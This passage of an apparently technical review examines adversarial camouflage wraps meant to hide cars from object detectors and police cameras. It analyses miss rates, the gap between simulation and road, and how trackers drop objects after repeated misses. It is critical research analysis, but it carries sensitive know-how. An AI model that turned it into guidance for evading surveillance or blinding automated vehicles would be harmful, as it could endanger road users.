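|---|---|---|---|---|
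| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87 | 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66 | 10.50 |
| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39 | 7.35 |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10 | 12.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60 | 10.40 |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

AP50 fell for all six detectors, which Di and colleagues take as confirmation that the pattern works, but the miss rate rose for only four. Faster R-CNN had the largest drop in AP50, which on its own would suggest that the wrap fooled it most, yet it missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one.

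The three YOLO models missed the plain car about equally often, but the wrap raised the miss rate by 13 percentage points for YOLOv5, 6 for YOLOv8 and 3 for YOLO11. Di and colleagues point out that the pattern was computed against YOLOv3, so the effect shrinks as the detectors get further from that target. This is only mild evidence that optimising the pattern contributed to the effect, because newer detectors may also cope better with any unusual paintwork, and a random wrap could then produce the same order.

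Many of the misses also occurred because the detector gave a correct box too low a score. Precision can't exceed 1, so a detector with an AP50 of 94% must find most of the cars at some threshold. For YOLOv5, at most 6 to 12 in every 100 wrapped cars had no correct box, depending on how the software draws the end of the precision-recall curve, while the published miss rate is 17 in 100. YOLOv5 drew a correct box for the rest of the missed cars, and an operator could recover them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

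### From simulation to the road

Di and colleagues also report miss rates for three of the detectors in simulation and on a scale model. The rates are in per cent, with the plain car first and the painted one second.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Peugeot |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 → 59.50 | 31.56 → 19.84 | 3.87 → 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 4.66 → 10.50 |
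| RT-DETR | 13.09 → 63.27 | 32.78 → 62.78 | 0.00 → 2.50 |

For YOLOv5, the pattern raised the miss rate by 30.72 percentage points in simulation and by 13.13 on the Peugeot. The effect therefore shrank by

$$1 - \frac{13.13}{30.72} \approx 57\%$$

This comparison ignores how often the detector found the plain car. In simulation YOLOv5 found it in only 71.22% of images, so the pattern had fewer detections to destroy. Dividing each rise by the share of cars that the detector found unpainted gives

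$$\frac{30.72}{71.22} \approx 43.1\% \qquad\qquad \frac{13.13}{96.13} \approx 13.7\%$$

The pattern reduced YOLOv5's detections by 43.1% in simulation and 13.7% on the road, so its effect was about 68% smaller on the road. The effect shrank much more for the other two detectors.

| Detector | Rise in simulation | Rise on Peugeot | Reduction | Detections lost in simulation | Detections lost on Peugeot | Reduction |
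|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 30.72 points | 13.13 points | 57% | 43.1% | 13.7% | 68% |
| YOLOv8 | 34.00 points | 5.84 points | 83% | 48.0% | 6.1% | 87% |
| RT-DETR | 50.18 points | 2.50 points | 95% | 57.7% | 2.5% | 96% |

Di and colleagues put the pattern's loss of strength between simulation and the road at "approximately 60%", but that figure is for YOLOv5, and the pattern lost more against the other two detectors. RT-DETR was the easiest of the three to fool in simulation but the hardest on the road, so anyone choosing the safest detector from the simulated results would have rejected the best one.

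On one measure, the wrap did better on the road than in simulation. It multiplied YOLOv5's misses by 2.1 in simulation and by 4.4 on the Peugeot, because YOLOv5 hardly ever missed the plain Peugeot. Even with misses more than quadrupled, YOLOv5 still found the wrapped car in 83 of every 100 photographs.

The difference in starting points also affects what the 57% means. A detector that already misses 29% of plain cars probably detects many of the others with low confidence, so a small drop pushes those below the threshold. The detectors' confidence on the plain Peugeot was further above the threshold. Some of the reduction may therefore come from easier photographs rather than a weaker pattern.

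The wrap looks even weaker on AP50–95, a stricter measure that takes the mean of average precision at overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so rewards boxes that fit the car closely. In simulation, the pattern lowered AP50–95 from 57.55% to 22.88% for YOLOv8 and from 70.71% to 24.61% for RT-DETR. On the Peugeot, the wrap raised it slightly, from 87.85% to 88.40% for YOLOv8 and from 88.30% to 90.72% for RT-DETR. When these detectors found the wrapped car, they outlined it at least as well as they did the unwrapped car.

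### The odd result on the scale model

Di and colleagues describe the paint's effect as weakening steadily from simulation to scale model to real car. The miss rates for YOLOv8 and RT-DETR fit that description, but those for YOLOv5 don't. On the scale model, YOLOv5's miss rate fell, but its precision also fell sharply. Wrong boxes rose from about two to about 97 for every 100 cars in the photographs.

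One possible reason is how the software picks a confidence threshold. Di and colleagues state a threshold of 0.25, but their published miss rates can't all come from counting misses in photographs with one car each. If 200 of the 394 daytime photographs show the wrapped car, 34 misses give YOLOv5's 17.00%, 21 give YOLOv8's 10.50% and five give RT-DETR's 2.50%. But YOLO11's 7.35% would require 14.7 misses, and no other split of the photographs gives whole numbers for all four.

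They cite the Ultralytics software for the YOLO models. Its standard validation routine picks the threshold that best balances precision and recall on each set of photographs, then takes recall from an interpolated curve, which can produce fractions like this. If the published figures come from that routine, the plain and painted cars may have had different thresholds. A lower threshold for the painted cars would accept more boxes, both correct and incorrect, lowering both the miss rate and precision.

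That can't be the whole explanation, because the routine would have set a higher threshold if that had removed the wrong boxes without losing many correct ones. Many of the wrong boxes must have had fairly high scores, so the pattern probably did make YOLOv5 report objects that weren't there. Publishing the raw confidence scores would show how much each cause contributed.

Results on the scale model were a poor predictor of results on the real car. The paint made YOLOv5 miss the scale model less often, but the wrap made it miss the Peugeot more often. RT-DETR lost about 45% of its detections on the scale model and only 2.5% on the Peugeot. The detectors also missed the plain scale model in 32% to 40% of cases, which suggests that they had trouble recognizing the model itself.

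### How much the Peugeot test can support

The pattern was computed for a different vehicle, so the real test changed the car as well as moving from simulation to the road. A pattern computed for the Peugeot might have kept more of its effect. The reductions of 57% to 95% therefore reflect both changes combined.

The six detectors also don't include YOLOv3, the model that the pattern was computed against, so nobody knows how well the wrap works against it on the road. A white-box attacker might get better results than these. But transfer between detectors doesn't by itself explain the drop from simulation to the road, because YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR weren't the target in simulation either.

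SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one. Di and colleagues say one possible reason is that the plain and wrapped photographs were taken a week apart. If a change in the weather or camera positions lowered Faster R-CNN's miss rate by 3.2 points, a similar change could presumably explain the smaller rises for YOLO11 (2.96 points) and RT-DETR (2.50 points).

If half of the 394 photographs show each version of the car, and every photograph is treated as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 7 to 19 points for YOLOv5, 1 to 11 for YOLOv8 and −2 to 8 for YOLO11. The true intervals are wider because neighbouring photographs are so alike. Only the YOLOv5 rise is clearly more than chance, and without a control wrap it can't be attributed to the optimisation.

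### Evening and drone photographs

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of cases, compared with 17% by day. Faster R-CNN missed it in 0.5% and SSD in none. The researchers conclude that poor light weakens the camouflage because the camera no longer records the fine detail and the detector relies instead on the car's outline, wheels and windows.

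They may be right that the fading light weakened the pattern, and the scale-model tests of R-PGA did find one rival pattern much weaker in low light. But fading light could at most cancel the pattern's effect, returning a detector to its miss rate for the plain car. By day, SSD missed the plain car in 14.1% of cases and Faster R-CNN in 13.6%. In the evening, both missed the wrapped car far less often than that, so something else must have made the car easier to detect in these photographs, perhaps a closer camera or a tidier background. Separating this from the effect of fading light would require evening photographs of the plain car.

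The drone test is smaller, with 26 overhead photographs. Di and colleagues show examples from it in which YOLOv5 labels the car "snowboard", Faster R-CNN labels it "bottle", and YOLOv9 and DETR both label it "cell phone". They explain that an overhead camera sees mostly the patterned roof and few of the uncovered parts, and they call the result a fundamental weakness that detectors of different designs share.

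The study gives no error rate for its 26 photographs, which can show that such errors happen but are too few to estimate precisely how often. If a detector had failed in 13 of the 26, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 30% to 70%.

The larger problem is that there are no drone photographs of the plain car. Detectors trained on COCO learn mostly from pictures taken near the ground, and in the simulated tests described earlier, YOLOv3 often missed even unpainted cars from steep angles. From above, a plain car is a rounded rectangle with dark glass, and a detector might well classify it as a phone too. Drone photographs taken before the wrap went on would have shown whether the detector made the same mistake on the plain car.

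### A Toyota and a police camera

The Peugeot test used public detectors on stored photographs, but a driver who wants to avoid surveillance faces closed commercial systems. In 2026, Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project tested its patterns against a camera made by Flock Safety, which sells number-plate readers to police departments across the United States. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, Flock says its system can also identify a vehicle by make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and stickers.

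On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media drove a wrapped 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch. Cluley (2026) reported in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. The wrap left the number plate uncovered, and Swearingen acknowledged that the wheels had been a challenge.

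The public could do little to check the claim at that point. Carscoops noted that it rested on a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* found that the project's own material gave little technical explanation. Swearingen also had a commercial interest, since a crowdfunding campaign for noRecognition clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

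The project's most quoted numbers come from computer tests. Fast Company Middle East reports 31.7 million digital trials, and Swearingen says the resulting patterns defeat all 11 open-source algorithms in the set. A commercial camera may use a modified model, different training data or extra sensors, so these results don't support the claim in several reports that the patterns beat Flock's cameras. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hamradio.my blog post, lists the 11 as models for finding people and faces, and says the clothing tests subtract the effect of a plain black garment. Success on clothing would be weak evidence that the patterns work on a vehicle.

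The September account, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*, was less favourable. In Donut Media's test, the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the team covered the windows too, the camera failed to trigger.

The August reports don't make clear whether the windows were covered at Def Con. If they were, the reports left out the condition the success depended on. Otherwise, the wrap worked on one occasion and failed on another. Either way, no reliable result supports the claim that a body wrap hides a car from a Flock camera.

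Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence that a vehicle is present is at least 75%. If that figure, which comes from Swearingen and not Flock, is right, the wrap on the Yaris only had to lower the confidence from just over 90% to below 75%. The wrapped Peugeot had to score below 0.25 to count as missed, so the Yaris seems to have failed an easier test, although scores from different detectors aren't on a common scale.

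Covering the windows with the pattern stopped the camera system from detecting the car, but it also hid a feature that helps a detector recognise a car. Either the extra pattern or the hidden windows, or both, could explain the result.

| | Windows clear | Windows covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain body | Camera detected the car | No result reported |
| Patterned body | Camera detected the car | Camera did not trigger |

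The empty cell, an unwrapped Yaris with plain film over its windows, is the control that would matter most. It would show whether the pattern helped prevent detection or whether covering the windows was enough. Di and colleagues found that the Peugeot's windows, wheels and headlights sometimes led to its detection, so covering the Yaris's windows is a plausible explanation. Carscoops suggests that the camera also uses the wheels and the car's heat, and coloured ink can do little to hide heat.

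Carscoops also doesn't say how many passes the car made, which affects how much the result shows. After one pass without a trigger, the camera could still be catching the car on up to 95% of passes, at 95% confidence. Ten passes without a trigger would lower that limit to 26%, and 59 would lower it to just under 5%. The passes would also have to cover different speeds, lanes and times of day, since one clear image is enough for the camera to catch the car.

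Even if the result holds up, it is nearly useless to a driver, who can't see out through covered windows. Carscoops also observes that anyone could easily pick out the Yaris among other cars. The academic tests left the glass clear so that drivers could see out, and that clear glass seems to be a large part of why their wraps fail.

### Other trials on real vehicles

Di and colleagues believe theirs is the first quantitative test of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle. The claim depends on a narrow meaning of "full coverage". The 2019 test of the Volvo and the Volkswagen also put a computed pattern on full-size cars and counted the results, and Lyu and colleagues wrapped their Audi in the same year as the Peugeot study. The Audi results aren't directly comparable with the Peugeot's miss rates, because Lyu and colleagues attacked a multi-camera system and calculated success differently.

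Other teams have covered less of the vehicle, as with the roof patches and flat screens described earlier. Di and colleagues cite two more trials, both from 2024. One put stickers on cars to fool infrared cameras, and the other used strips to fool detectors that search aerial images. Infrared cameras record heat rather than colour, so success with those stickers wouldn't show that a printed wrap works in daylight.

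The 2019 result is the hardest to reconcile with the Peugeot result. The 2019 detector recognized a car in only 24% of photographs of the patterned vehicles, whereas YOLOv5 detected the wrapped Peugeot in 83%. The 2019 photographs covered only a 90-degree arc around each car, and a designer can concentrate the pattern's effect within that arc. The Peugeot was photographed from all sides, including a rooftop view. The tests also used different detectors, and the Peugeot's wrap had come from another vehicle. Running YOLO11 on the 2019 photographs would show how much the detector matters, and sorting the Peugeot photographs by angle would show whether its wrap also works best over a narrow range of angles.

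## Finding where the effect is lost between simulation and road

The Peugeot wrap was much less effective on the road than in simulation, losing most of its effect. The road test changed the car, the light, the camera and the surroundings all at once, so the result can't show which change caused the loss. Designers need to know this to make a stronger pattern, and testers need to know it to predict from a simulation how a real wrap will perform.

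### The two parts of the gap

*R-PGA* defines the simulation-to-real gap as the difference between the distribution of simulated test images and the distribution of real photographs. This gap includes differences in the conditions sampled, such as camera angle, distance and light, because a simulator can cover the wrong range of conditions even if each image is perfectly realistic.

The measured effect of a wrap splits in the same way. Let $\Delta_{sim}(c)$ be the rise in the miss rate that the wrap causes in rendered images under conditions $c$, and let $\Delta_{real}(c)$ be the rise in photographs taken under the same conditions. If $C_{sim}$ and $C_{real}$ are the mixes of conditions in the two tests, then

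$$\mathbb{E}_{C_{sim}}[\Delta_{sim}] - \mathbb{E}_{C_{real}}[\Delta_{real}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C_{sim}}[\Delta_{sim}] - \mathbb{E}_{C_{real}}[\Delta_{sim}]}_{\text{conditions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C_{real}}[\Delta_{sim} - \Delta_{real}]}_{\text{images}}$$

Suppose a wrap raises the simulated miss rate by 20 points for a low camera and 60 for a high one. The average rise is 40 points if the simulated test uses both heights equally. If nine tenths of the road photographs come from a low camera, the simulated rise for that mix is 24 points. A measured rise of 14 points on the road would be 26 points below the simulated 40. The mix of camera heights accounts for 16 of those points, and the difference between renderings and photographs accounts for the other 10.

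The tester can remove those 16 points by recording the camera positions and weather on the road and rendering the same conditions in simulation. A more realistic renderer does not reduce the 16 points.

### Changing only the conditions

Lian and colleagues reviewed more than forty attack methods and found that most of their experiments used mismatched conditions. They then built a benchmark, PADetBench, and ran 8,256 evaluations, testing every pattern from the same positions and in the same places and weather.

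One comparison comes close to isolating how much of the effect is lost to weather, light and distance. Lian and colleagues first repeated the published test of the ACTIVE pattern without rain, snow, fog, night or long distances. The benchmark's main test covers a much wider range of these conditions. The figures are AP50 in per cent.

| Detector and conditions | Plain car | Random texture | ACTIVE |
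|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7, easy conditions | 93 | 85 | 41 |
| YOLOv7, full range | 91 | 77 | 76 |
| PVT, easy conditions | 89 | 78 | 51 |
| PVT, full range | 83 | 72 | 36 |

Under broader simulated conditions, ACTIVE's lead over a random texture against YOLOv7 shrank from 44 points to about 1. Fog and darkness wash out a pattern's colours, and distance blurs them, while the car's outline survives. Lian and colleagues conclude that broader conditions expose how weak existing attacks are. But against PVT, a transformer-based detector, ACTIVE's lead grew from 27 points to 36. Unless the two tests used different versions of PVT, broader conditions can raise or lower an attack's lead, so a tester has to measure their contribution to the gap between simulation and road for each detector.

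Lian and colleagues also varied one condition at a time, with 100 images for each. When only the camera's height changed, Faster R-CNN found the plain car in 85% of cases, the randomly textured car in 49% and the ACTIVE car in 46%. YOLOv5 found the plain and randomly textured cars every time and the ACTIVE car in 74% of cases. Compared with a random texture, ACTIVE's optimisation therefore made almost no difference against Faster R-CNN, but it accounted for the whole effect against YOLOv5.

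The benchmark's overall finding that vehicle attacks are weak deserves somewhat less weight because some of the patterns it tests were designed to fool depth estimation or aerial detection. The benchmark also can't measure how much of the gap comes from differences between simulated and real images, because all its images come from the CARLA simulator.

### What differs between a rendering and a photograph

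Researchers who lose part of an effect outside the simulator usually name a cause without testing it. Liu and colleagues, for example, attributed the loss on their 1:18 model to CARLA's scenes. The PAV-Camou paper attributes the loss to training images that don't look enough like photographs and to poor methods of applying the pattern to a car. Several other causes would fit the same results.

Some of the differences are on the car itself. The real body has panel gaps and curves that the 3D model lacks, so parts of the pattern end up in the wrong place. Ink shifts the colours, and the film reflects the real sky, which the renderer only approximates. The unpainted parts differ too. Real windows show seats and reflections that help the detector recognise a car, and some of these cues are missing if the simulator draws the windows as dark panes.

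A detector's score for a car also depends on the background, so the same car may be easier or harder to detect on an empty simulated street than in a crowded car park.

The camera's lens then blurs the image, its sensor adds noise, and its software adjusts the exposure, sharpens edges and compresses the file. Most JPEG files store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so small neighbouring patches of equally bright red and green can merge into a muddy yellow before the detector receives the image.

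Human judgement is a poor guide to how much this matters. Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated pictures in a set, then reveal that all of them came from Unreal Engine. A person may well mistake these pictures for photographs, but a detector trained on photographs can still respond to them differently.

### Starting with a weakened detector

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the public versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 performed worse on CARLA images, so both models were trained further on CARLA before being attacked. Lyu and colleagues had to do the same with their bird's-eye-view models. In the Peugeot study, YOLOv5 missed 29% of plain cars in simulation and 4% on the road. An attack tested on rendered images may therefore be tested against a detector that is already close to failing.

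A detector's confidence runs from 0 to 1, which squeezes differences near the ends. Log-odds remove most of that squeezing:

$$\ell(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the Peugeot example from the start, the wrap lowered the confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, a fall of 1.15 in log-odds. The car stayed far above the threshold of 0.25. If the same detector had given the plain car only 0.50 in a rendered image, the same fall would have left 0.24, and the car would have counted as missed. The paint would have had the same strength in both pictures. (A real pattern won't lower every score by the same log-odds, but the example shows how much the starting point matters.)

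Random textures provide some evidence that this happens. In *ACTIVE*'s simulated test, a random texture lowered AP50 for the public YOLOv3 from 86% to 67%. After Li and colleagues had retrained their detectors on CARLA, random textures did almost nothing:

| Detector and CARLA town | Plain car | Random texture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, Town 4 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 56.2 |
| YOLOv3, Town 4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 65.8 |
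| YOLOv5, Town 3 | 99.1 | 95.6 | 49.5 |
| YOLOv3, Town 3 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 54.9 |

Much of the drop in detection that random paint causes in other simulated tests may therefore come from the detector's unfamiliarity with rendered cars. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues placed the camera 20 metres behind the car, while *ACTIVE* used many directions. Retraining also didn't protect the detector against every unoptimised change. A random patch on the car lowered YOLOv5's AP50 in Town 4 from 99.8% to 24.3%, and an optimised patch lowered it only a little further, to 16.5%.

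A weak baseline can inflate the effect of camouflage, but it doesn't explain all of it. In the DAS column, an optimised pattern still cut AP50 by a third to a half for detectors that found the plain car almost perfectly.

Most of Lian and colleagues' detectors had a recall above 90% for the plain car in CARLA, which also seems to count against the argument. However, AP50 was often lower. ATSS, a one-stage detector, had a recall of 97% but an AP50 of 83%. This happens when a detector draws a box on the car but gives some false boxes higher scores. High recall therefore doesn't rule out a weakened detector, and the raw confidence scores would be better evidence.

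Retraining on simulated images trains the detector on CARLA's small collection of cars, and a score above 99% may be higher than the same detector would get on a real road. If a team then tests its photographs with the original weights, it has changed both the detector and the images. A simpler correction is to keep the published weights and compare only simulated and real images in which the detector's confidence for the plain car is about the same.

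### How simulation can understate an attack

If a detector already misses the plain car in half of the rendered images, even a perfect pattern can raise the miss rate by only 50 percentage points. On the road, where the detector finds nearly every plain car, the same pattern could raise it by almost 100 points.

This ceiling shows up in *R-PGA*'s results for YOLOv3. The plain car's AP50 was 0.53 in CARLA and 0.91 on the 1:24 model. The table gives each pattern's drop in AP50 from the plain car's value, both in absolute terms and as a share of that value.

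| Pattern | Drop in CARLA | Drop on model | Share lost in CARLA | Share lost on model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 0.18 | 0.08 | 34% | 9% |
| GRAC | 0.37 | 0.29 | 71% | 31% |
| GCAC | 0.40 | 0.35 | 77% | 38% |
| ACTIVE | 0.33 | 0.58 | 63% | 64% |
| RAUCA's successor | 0.41 | 0.57 | 79% | 62% |
| R-PGA | 0.50 | 0.63 | 96% | 69% |

Counted in points, the last three patterns did better on the physical model than in simulation. Counted as shares, only ACTIVE kept its full effect. A paper could use the same photographs to argue that simulation overstates R-PGA's pattern or understates it, so readers need the plain-car figures. (*R-PGA* prints these CARLA scores twice and assigns five of them to different patterns the second time. With the other labels, the same three patterns still have larger drops on the model.)

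The low starting value in CARLA comes partly from the camera angles and partly from the images. The simulated test used ten angles, from level to straight down, while the photographs used only 30 and 60 degrees. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports CARLA results for the plain car at those two angles, 0.96 and 0.45, which average 0.71. By this rough estimate, the angles account for about half of the difference between 0.53 in CARLA and 0.91 in the photographs, and the images account for the rest. The estimate combines two studies with different distances and light, so it could be well off.

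Simulation can understate an attack in other ways. A benchmark full of fog and darkness tests a pattern under harder conditions than a road test on a clear afternoon. Game engines also switch to blurrier copies of a texture for distant objects, which may remove detail that a good camera would record.

### From screen to paper to cloth

The most useful early attempt to find where the effect is lost involved people rather than cars. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) computed patches to hide a person from a detector, then tested them on a screen, on posters, on small paper figures and on clothes.

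On screen, YOLOv2's average precision for people was 64% without a patch, 52% with a random one, 48% with a plain grey one and 11% with the best patch optimized against it. The researchers then printed ten patches as posters and took 630 photographs, including controls, of people holding them in 15 places. The optimized patches still worked, and those that did well on screen tended to do well in print, but all were less effective in print than on screen.

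One control was the best patch held upside down. It had the same ink, colours and area but did poorly, so the arrangement of the pattern mattered. Car tests lack this kind of strict control. Turning a flat patch upside down takes almost no extra work, but a car wrap would need a second print, with the design turned or mirrored on each panel.

The researchers considered three explanations for the loss:

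- The camera changes the picture through pixelation and compression.
- On screen, the artificial edges where the program pastes in the patch help the attack.
- A large printed poster looks different from the digital patch.

To find where the effect is lost, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 photographs of people, printed the patches separately at a matching size, laid them on top and photographed the result. The dolls avoid large-format printing and outdoor scenes, yet the patches worked only slightly better on them than on posters. Because the small prints looked faithful to the originals, the researchers concluded that the camera and its processing cause most of the loss.

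That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The paper doll was printed before it was photographed, and printing may shift colours in ways that a person doesn't notice but that affect a detector. Making the patch a separate piece of paper also removes the artificial edges. The researchers could have printed the digital picture with the patch already pasted in, then photographed that print. The likely cause would be the missing edges if the attack worked in this print but not on the doll, and the printer or camera if it failed in both.

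Projecting a pattern instead of printing it rules out ink as a cause of the lost effect. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* projected both ordinary and camouflaged pictures onto 3D-printed models and photographed the results. The ordinary pictures act as a control for the projector and the camera, but an incomplete one, because a camera can preserve everything a detector needs to recognise a car and still ruin the finer structure of a pattern.

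The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. FCOS, the detector that the posters had fooled most easily, was hard to fool with clothes, possibly because patterned shirts resemble clothing in its training photographs. How much of the effect is lost between two stages can therefore depend on the detector. Wu and colleagues also simulated crumpled cloth while computing a patch, and the patch became weaker both on screen and in print. They think the extra distortion made the optimisation harder. So adding a missing physical effect to the simulator doesn't guarantee a better pattern.

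These detectors are old and shirts differ from cars, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to how a modern wrap would perform. The paper-doll method still applies, because a team could put a printed pattern on a printed photograph of a car within an afternoon.

### Matching a real object with its rendering

The cleanest way to measure how much of the loss comes from differences between rendered and real images is to photograph an object, then render a copy in the same place, from the same camera and under the same sun. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) did this with obstacles and people, but not with adversarial paint.

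The system draws virtual objects, some of them made from 3D phone scans, into the live camera images of a real self-driving vehicle, a small two-seat electric car. It gets the vehicle's position from a precise satellite receiver and works out the sunlight from the location, time and weather. It adds shadows and hides any part of the object that should be behind something real. Because the road, background and camera are real, most of the remaining difference from real footage comes from the inserted object.

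For matched pairs of real and virtual objects, 4.9% of pixels differed by more than a tenth of the brightness range. A segmentation network outlined obstacles similarly in both, with an average overlap of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the vehicle drove towards a real object and then towards its virtual copy, it stopped without a collision both times, but the two stopping points were about 1.1 metres apart.

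Shen and colleagues call this a small gap, which is fair for ordinary obstacles. An adversarial pattern may be more sensitive to it, because the pattern's effect depends on particular combinations of colour. Some of the difference also comes from clouds moving while the team rearranged the obstacles, rather than from rendering. A second photograph of the same real object, taken after the same delay, would have shown how much the clouds contributed.

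A camouflage team could use the same design with one wrapped car. The team would photograph the empty site, photograph the car there from marked positions, and then render the car into the photographs of the empty site. Neither the Peugeot team nor the Audi team did this.

### Changing one stage at a time

A full diagnosis starts with the original simulation and replaces one part of it at a time with something closer to the real test. At every stage, the tester runs the same detector, with the same weights and threshold, on three versions of the car: plain, with a control wrap and with the optimised wrap. The tester also keeps the raw confidence scores, including those below the threshold.

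| Step | Change from the previous step | Likely cause if the effect weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: run the original simulated test | – |
| 2 | Render the camera positions, sun and weather of the road test | The first test sampled easier conditions |
| 3 | Put the rendered car into photographs of the empty test site | The background |
| 4 | Replace the body with a scan of the real one | Body shape, or a pattern that no longer fits |
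| 5 | Add realistic windows, lights and wheels | Unpainted parts |
| 6 | Use the measured colours and gloss of the printed film | Ink, film and reflections |
| 7 | Add the camera's blur, noise and compression | The camera |
| 8 | Photograph the real car | Anything the renderer still gets wrong |

The effect may also grow at some step, which would mean that the earlier simulation understated the attack.

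The plain car's scores help interpret each loss. Suppose fewer wrapped cars go undetected after step 3, and the log-odds for the plain and wrapped cars have risen by the same amount. Then the pattern is as strong as before, and the detector has become more confident about cars in real surroundings. If only the wrapped car's score has risen, the change has weakened the pattern. If the control wrap's score has risen just as much, the loss affects unusual paint in general rather than the optimised design specifically.

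Causes can interact, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a printer's colour shift and camera blur each reduce a pattern's effect by 5 points alone, but by 20 together. A tester who adds the colour shift first will attribute 5 points to the printer and 15 to the camera, and adding the blur first would swap those figures. Testers can check for this by running the two steps they most suspect of interacting in both orders and reporting any large difference as an interaction.

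The tester can also work backwards from the road, starting with a photograph of the wrapped car and pasting a rendered body over the real one, leaving the real windows and wheels in place. If the attack now succeeds, the real body's shape, colours or lighting caused the failure on the road, and the real windows are not enough for the detector to find the car. If the attack still fails, the tester can replace the windows and wheels next.

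A team without a scanner can still do the cheapest steps. It can render the car from the camera positions used in the road test, which takes only computer time. It can also print a rendered picture on good paper and photograph it, which tests the ink and camera together. If the pattern works in both tests but fails on the car, the cause is more likely to be the fit, the film, the light or the unpainted parts.

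### What simulation can establish by itself

The greatest advantage of simulation is that other people can repeat the test. Lian and colleagues reproduced 15 AP50 scores from the ACTIVE study, covering three detectors and five versions of the car's surface, and all were within two percentage points of the published values. No one has repeated a full-size wrap test with similar accuracy, and the weather alone would make that difficult.

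Simulation can also cover more cases than a road test. PADetBench has 7,200 images for each attack, compared with 394 daytime photographs of the plain and wrapped Peugeot combined. A simulator can repeat a scene exactly with different paint, or with no car at all, and it can put a barely visible car in front of a moving vehicle without endangering anyone.

These strengths are enough to support comparisons within the simulator. If a team adds one term to its loss function, changes nothing else and sees AP50 fall in repeated runs, it has shown that the term strengthens the attack on rendered cars. Simulation can also prove that a detector has a weakness, since a public detector that misses a rendered car has failed on an actual image. Teams can also use simulation to choose which angles and weather to test on the road, where time is scarce.

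Simulation can't establish how often a detector will miss a real car, and it can't reliably predict how detectors or patterns will rank on the road. RT-DETR was the easiest of three detectors to fool in simulation but the hardest on the Peugeot. Among the printed patterns, ACTIVE rose from fifth in simulation to second on the scale model. The danger could also be greater on the road than simulation suggests, because a detector that already performs poorly on rendered cars makes fewer correct detections for the pattern to prevent.

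## From missed frames to driving behaviour

Even an accurate miss rate from a road test is not enough to tell how often an automated vehicle would hit a painted car. The miss rate is measured one image at a time, but the vehicle receives around 20 images a second and decides when to brake based on many of them.

### What happens after the detector misses a car

The detector's boxes go to a tracker, a program that links boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. If the detector misses a car, the tracker estimates the car's current position and keeps tracking it, dropping it only after a set number of misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list settings from three sources. Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system, starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and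 drops it after six misses in a row. Autoware.AI, another driving system, uses three detections and five misses, and a research tracker uses four and 40. At 20 frames a second, six misses last 0.3 seconds and 40 last two seconds.

The vehicle may also carry radar or lidar, which measure distance with radio waves or laser light. A colour pattern computed to fool a camera-based detector is unlikely to work on them.

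The timing of the misses matters too. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 miles per hour, hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 20 metres, and gentler braking at 3.4 m/s² takes about 36. To stop for a parked car, the vehicle has to be tracking it by then. Finding the car at 10 metres would make the crash slower but wouldn't prevent it, and missing it at 80 metres does no harm if the detector finds it at 50. (Misses after this point can still matter if they make the vehicle release the brakes.)

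### A toy tracker

Suppose a tracker drops a car after ten misses in a row, and each frame is an independent trial with miss rate $m$. The chance that ten particular frames are all misses is $m^{10}$. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17% of photographs and the simulated car in about 60% of images, which gives

$$0.17^{10} \approx 0.00000002 \qquad\qquad 0.60^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 2 in 100 million and 6 in 1,000. A five-second approach contains 100 frames, so a run of ten misses has many places to start. Over the whole approach, the chance of at least one such run is about 1.5 in a million at the lower miss rate and one in five at the higher one.

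Real frames aren't independent, though. When a vehicle follows a painted car, the viewing angle and distance stay nearly the same for seconds at a time, so misses tend to cluster. The table shows three ways to reach the same 17% average.

| How the misses fall | Chance that ten frames from one viewpoint are all misses |
|---|---|
| 17% from every viewpoint | 2 in 100 million |
| 80% from a fifth of viewpoints, 1.25% from the rest | 2% |
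| Every frame from 17% of viewpoints, none from the rest | 17% |

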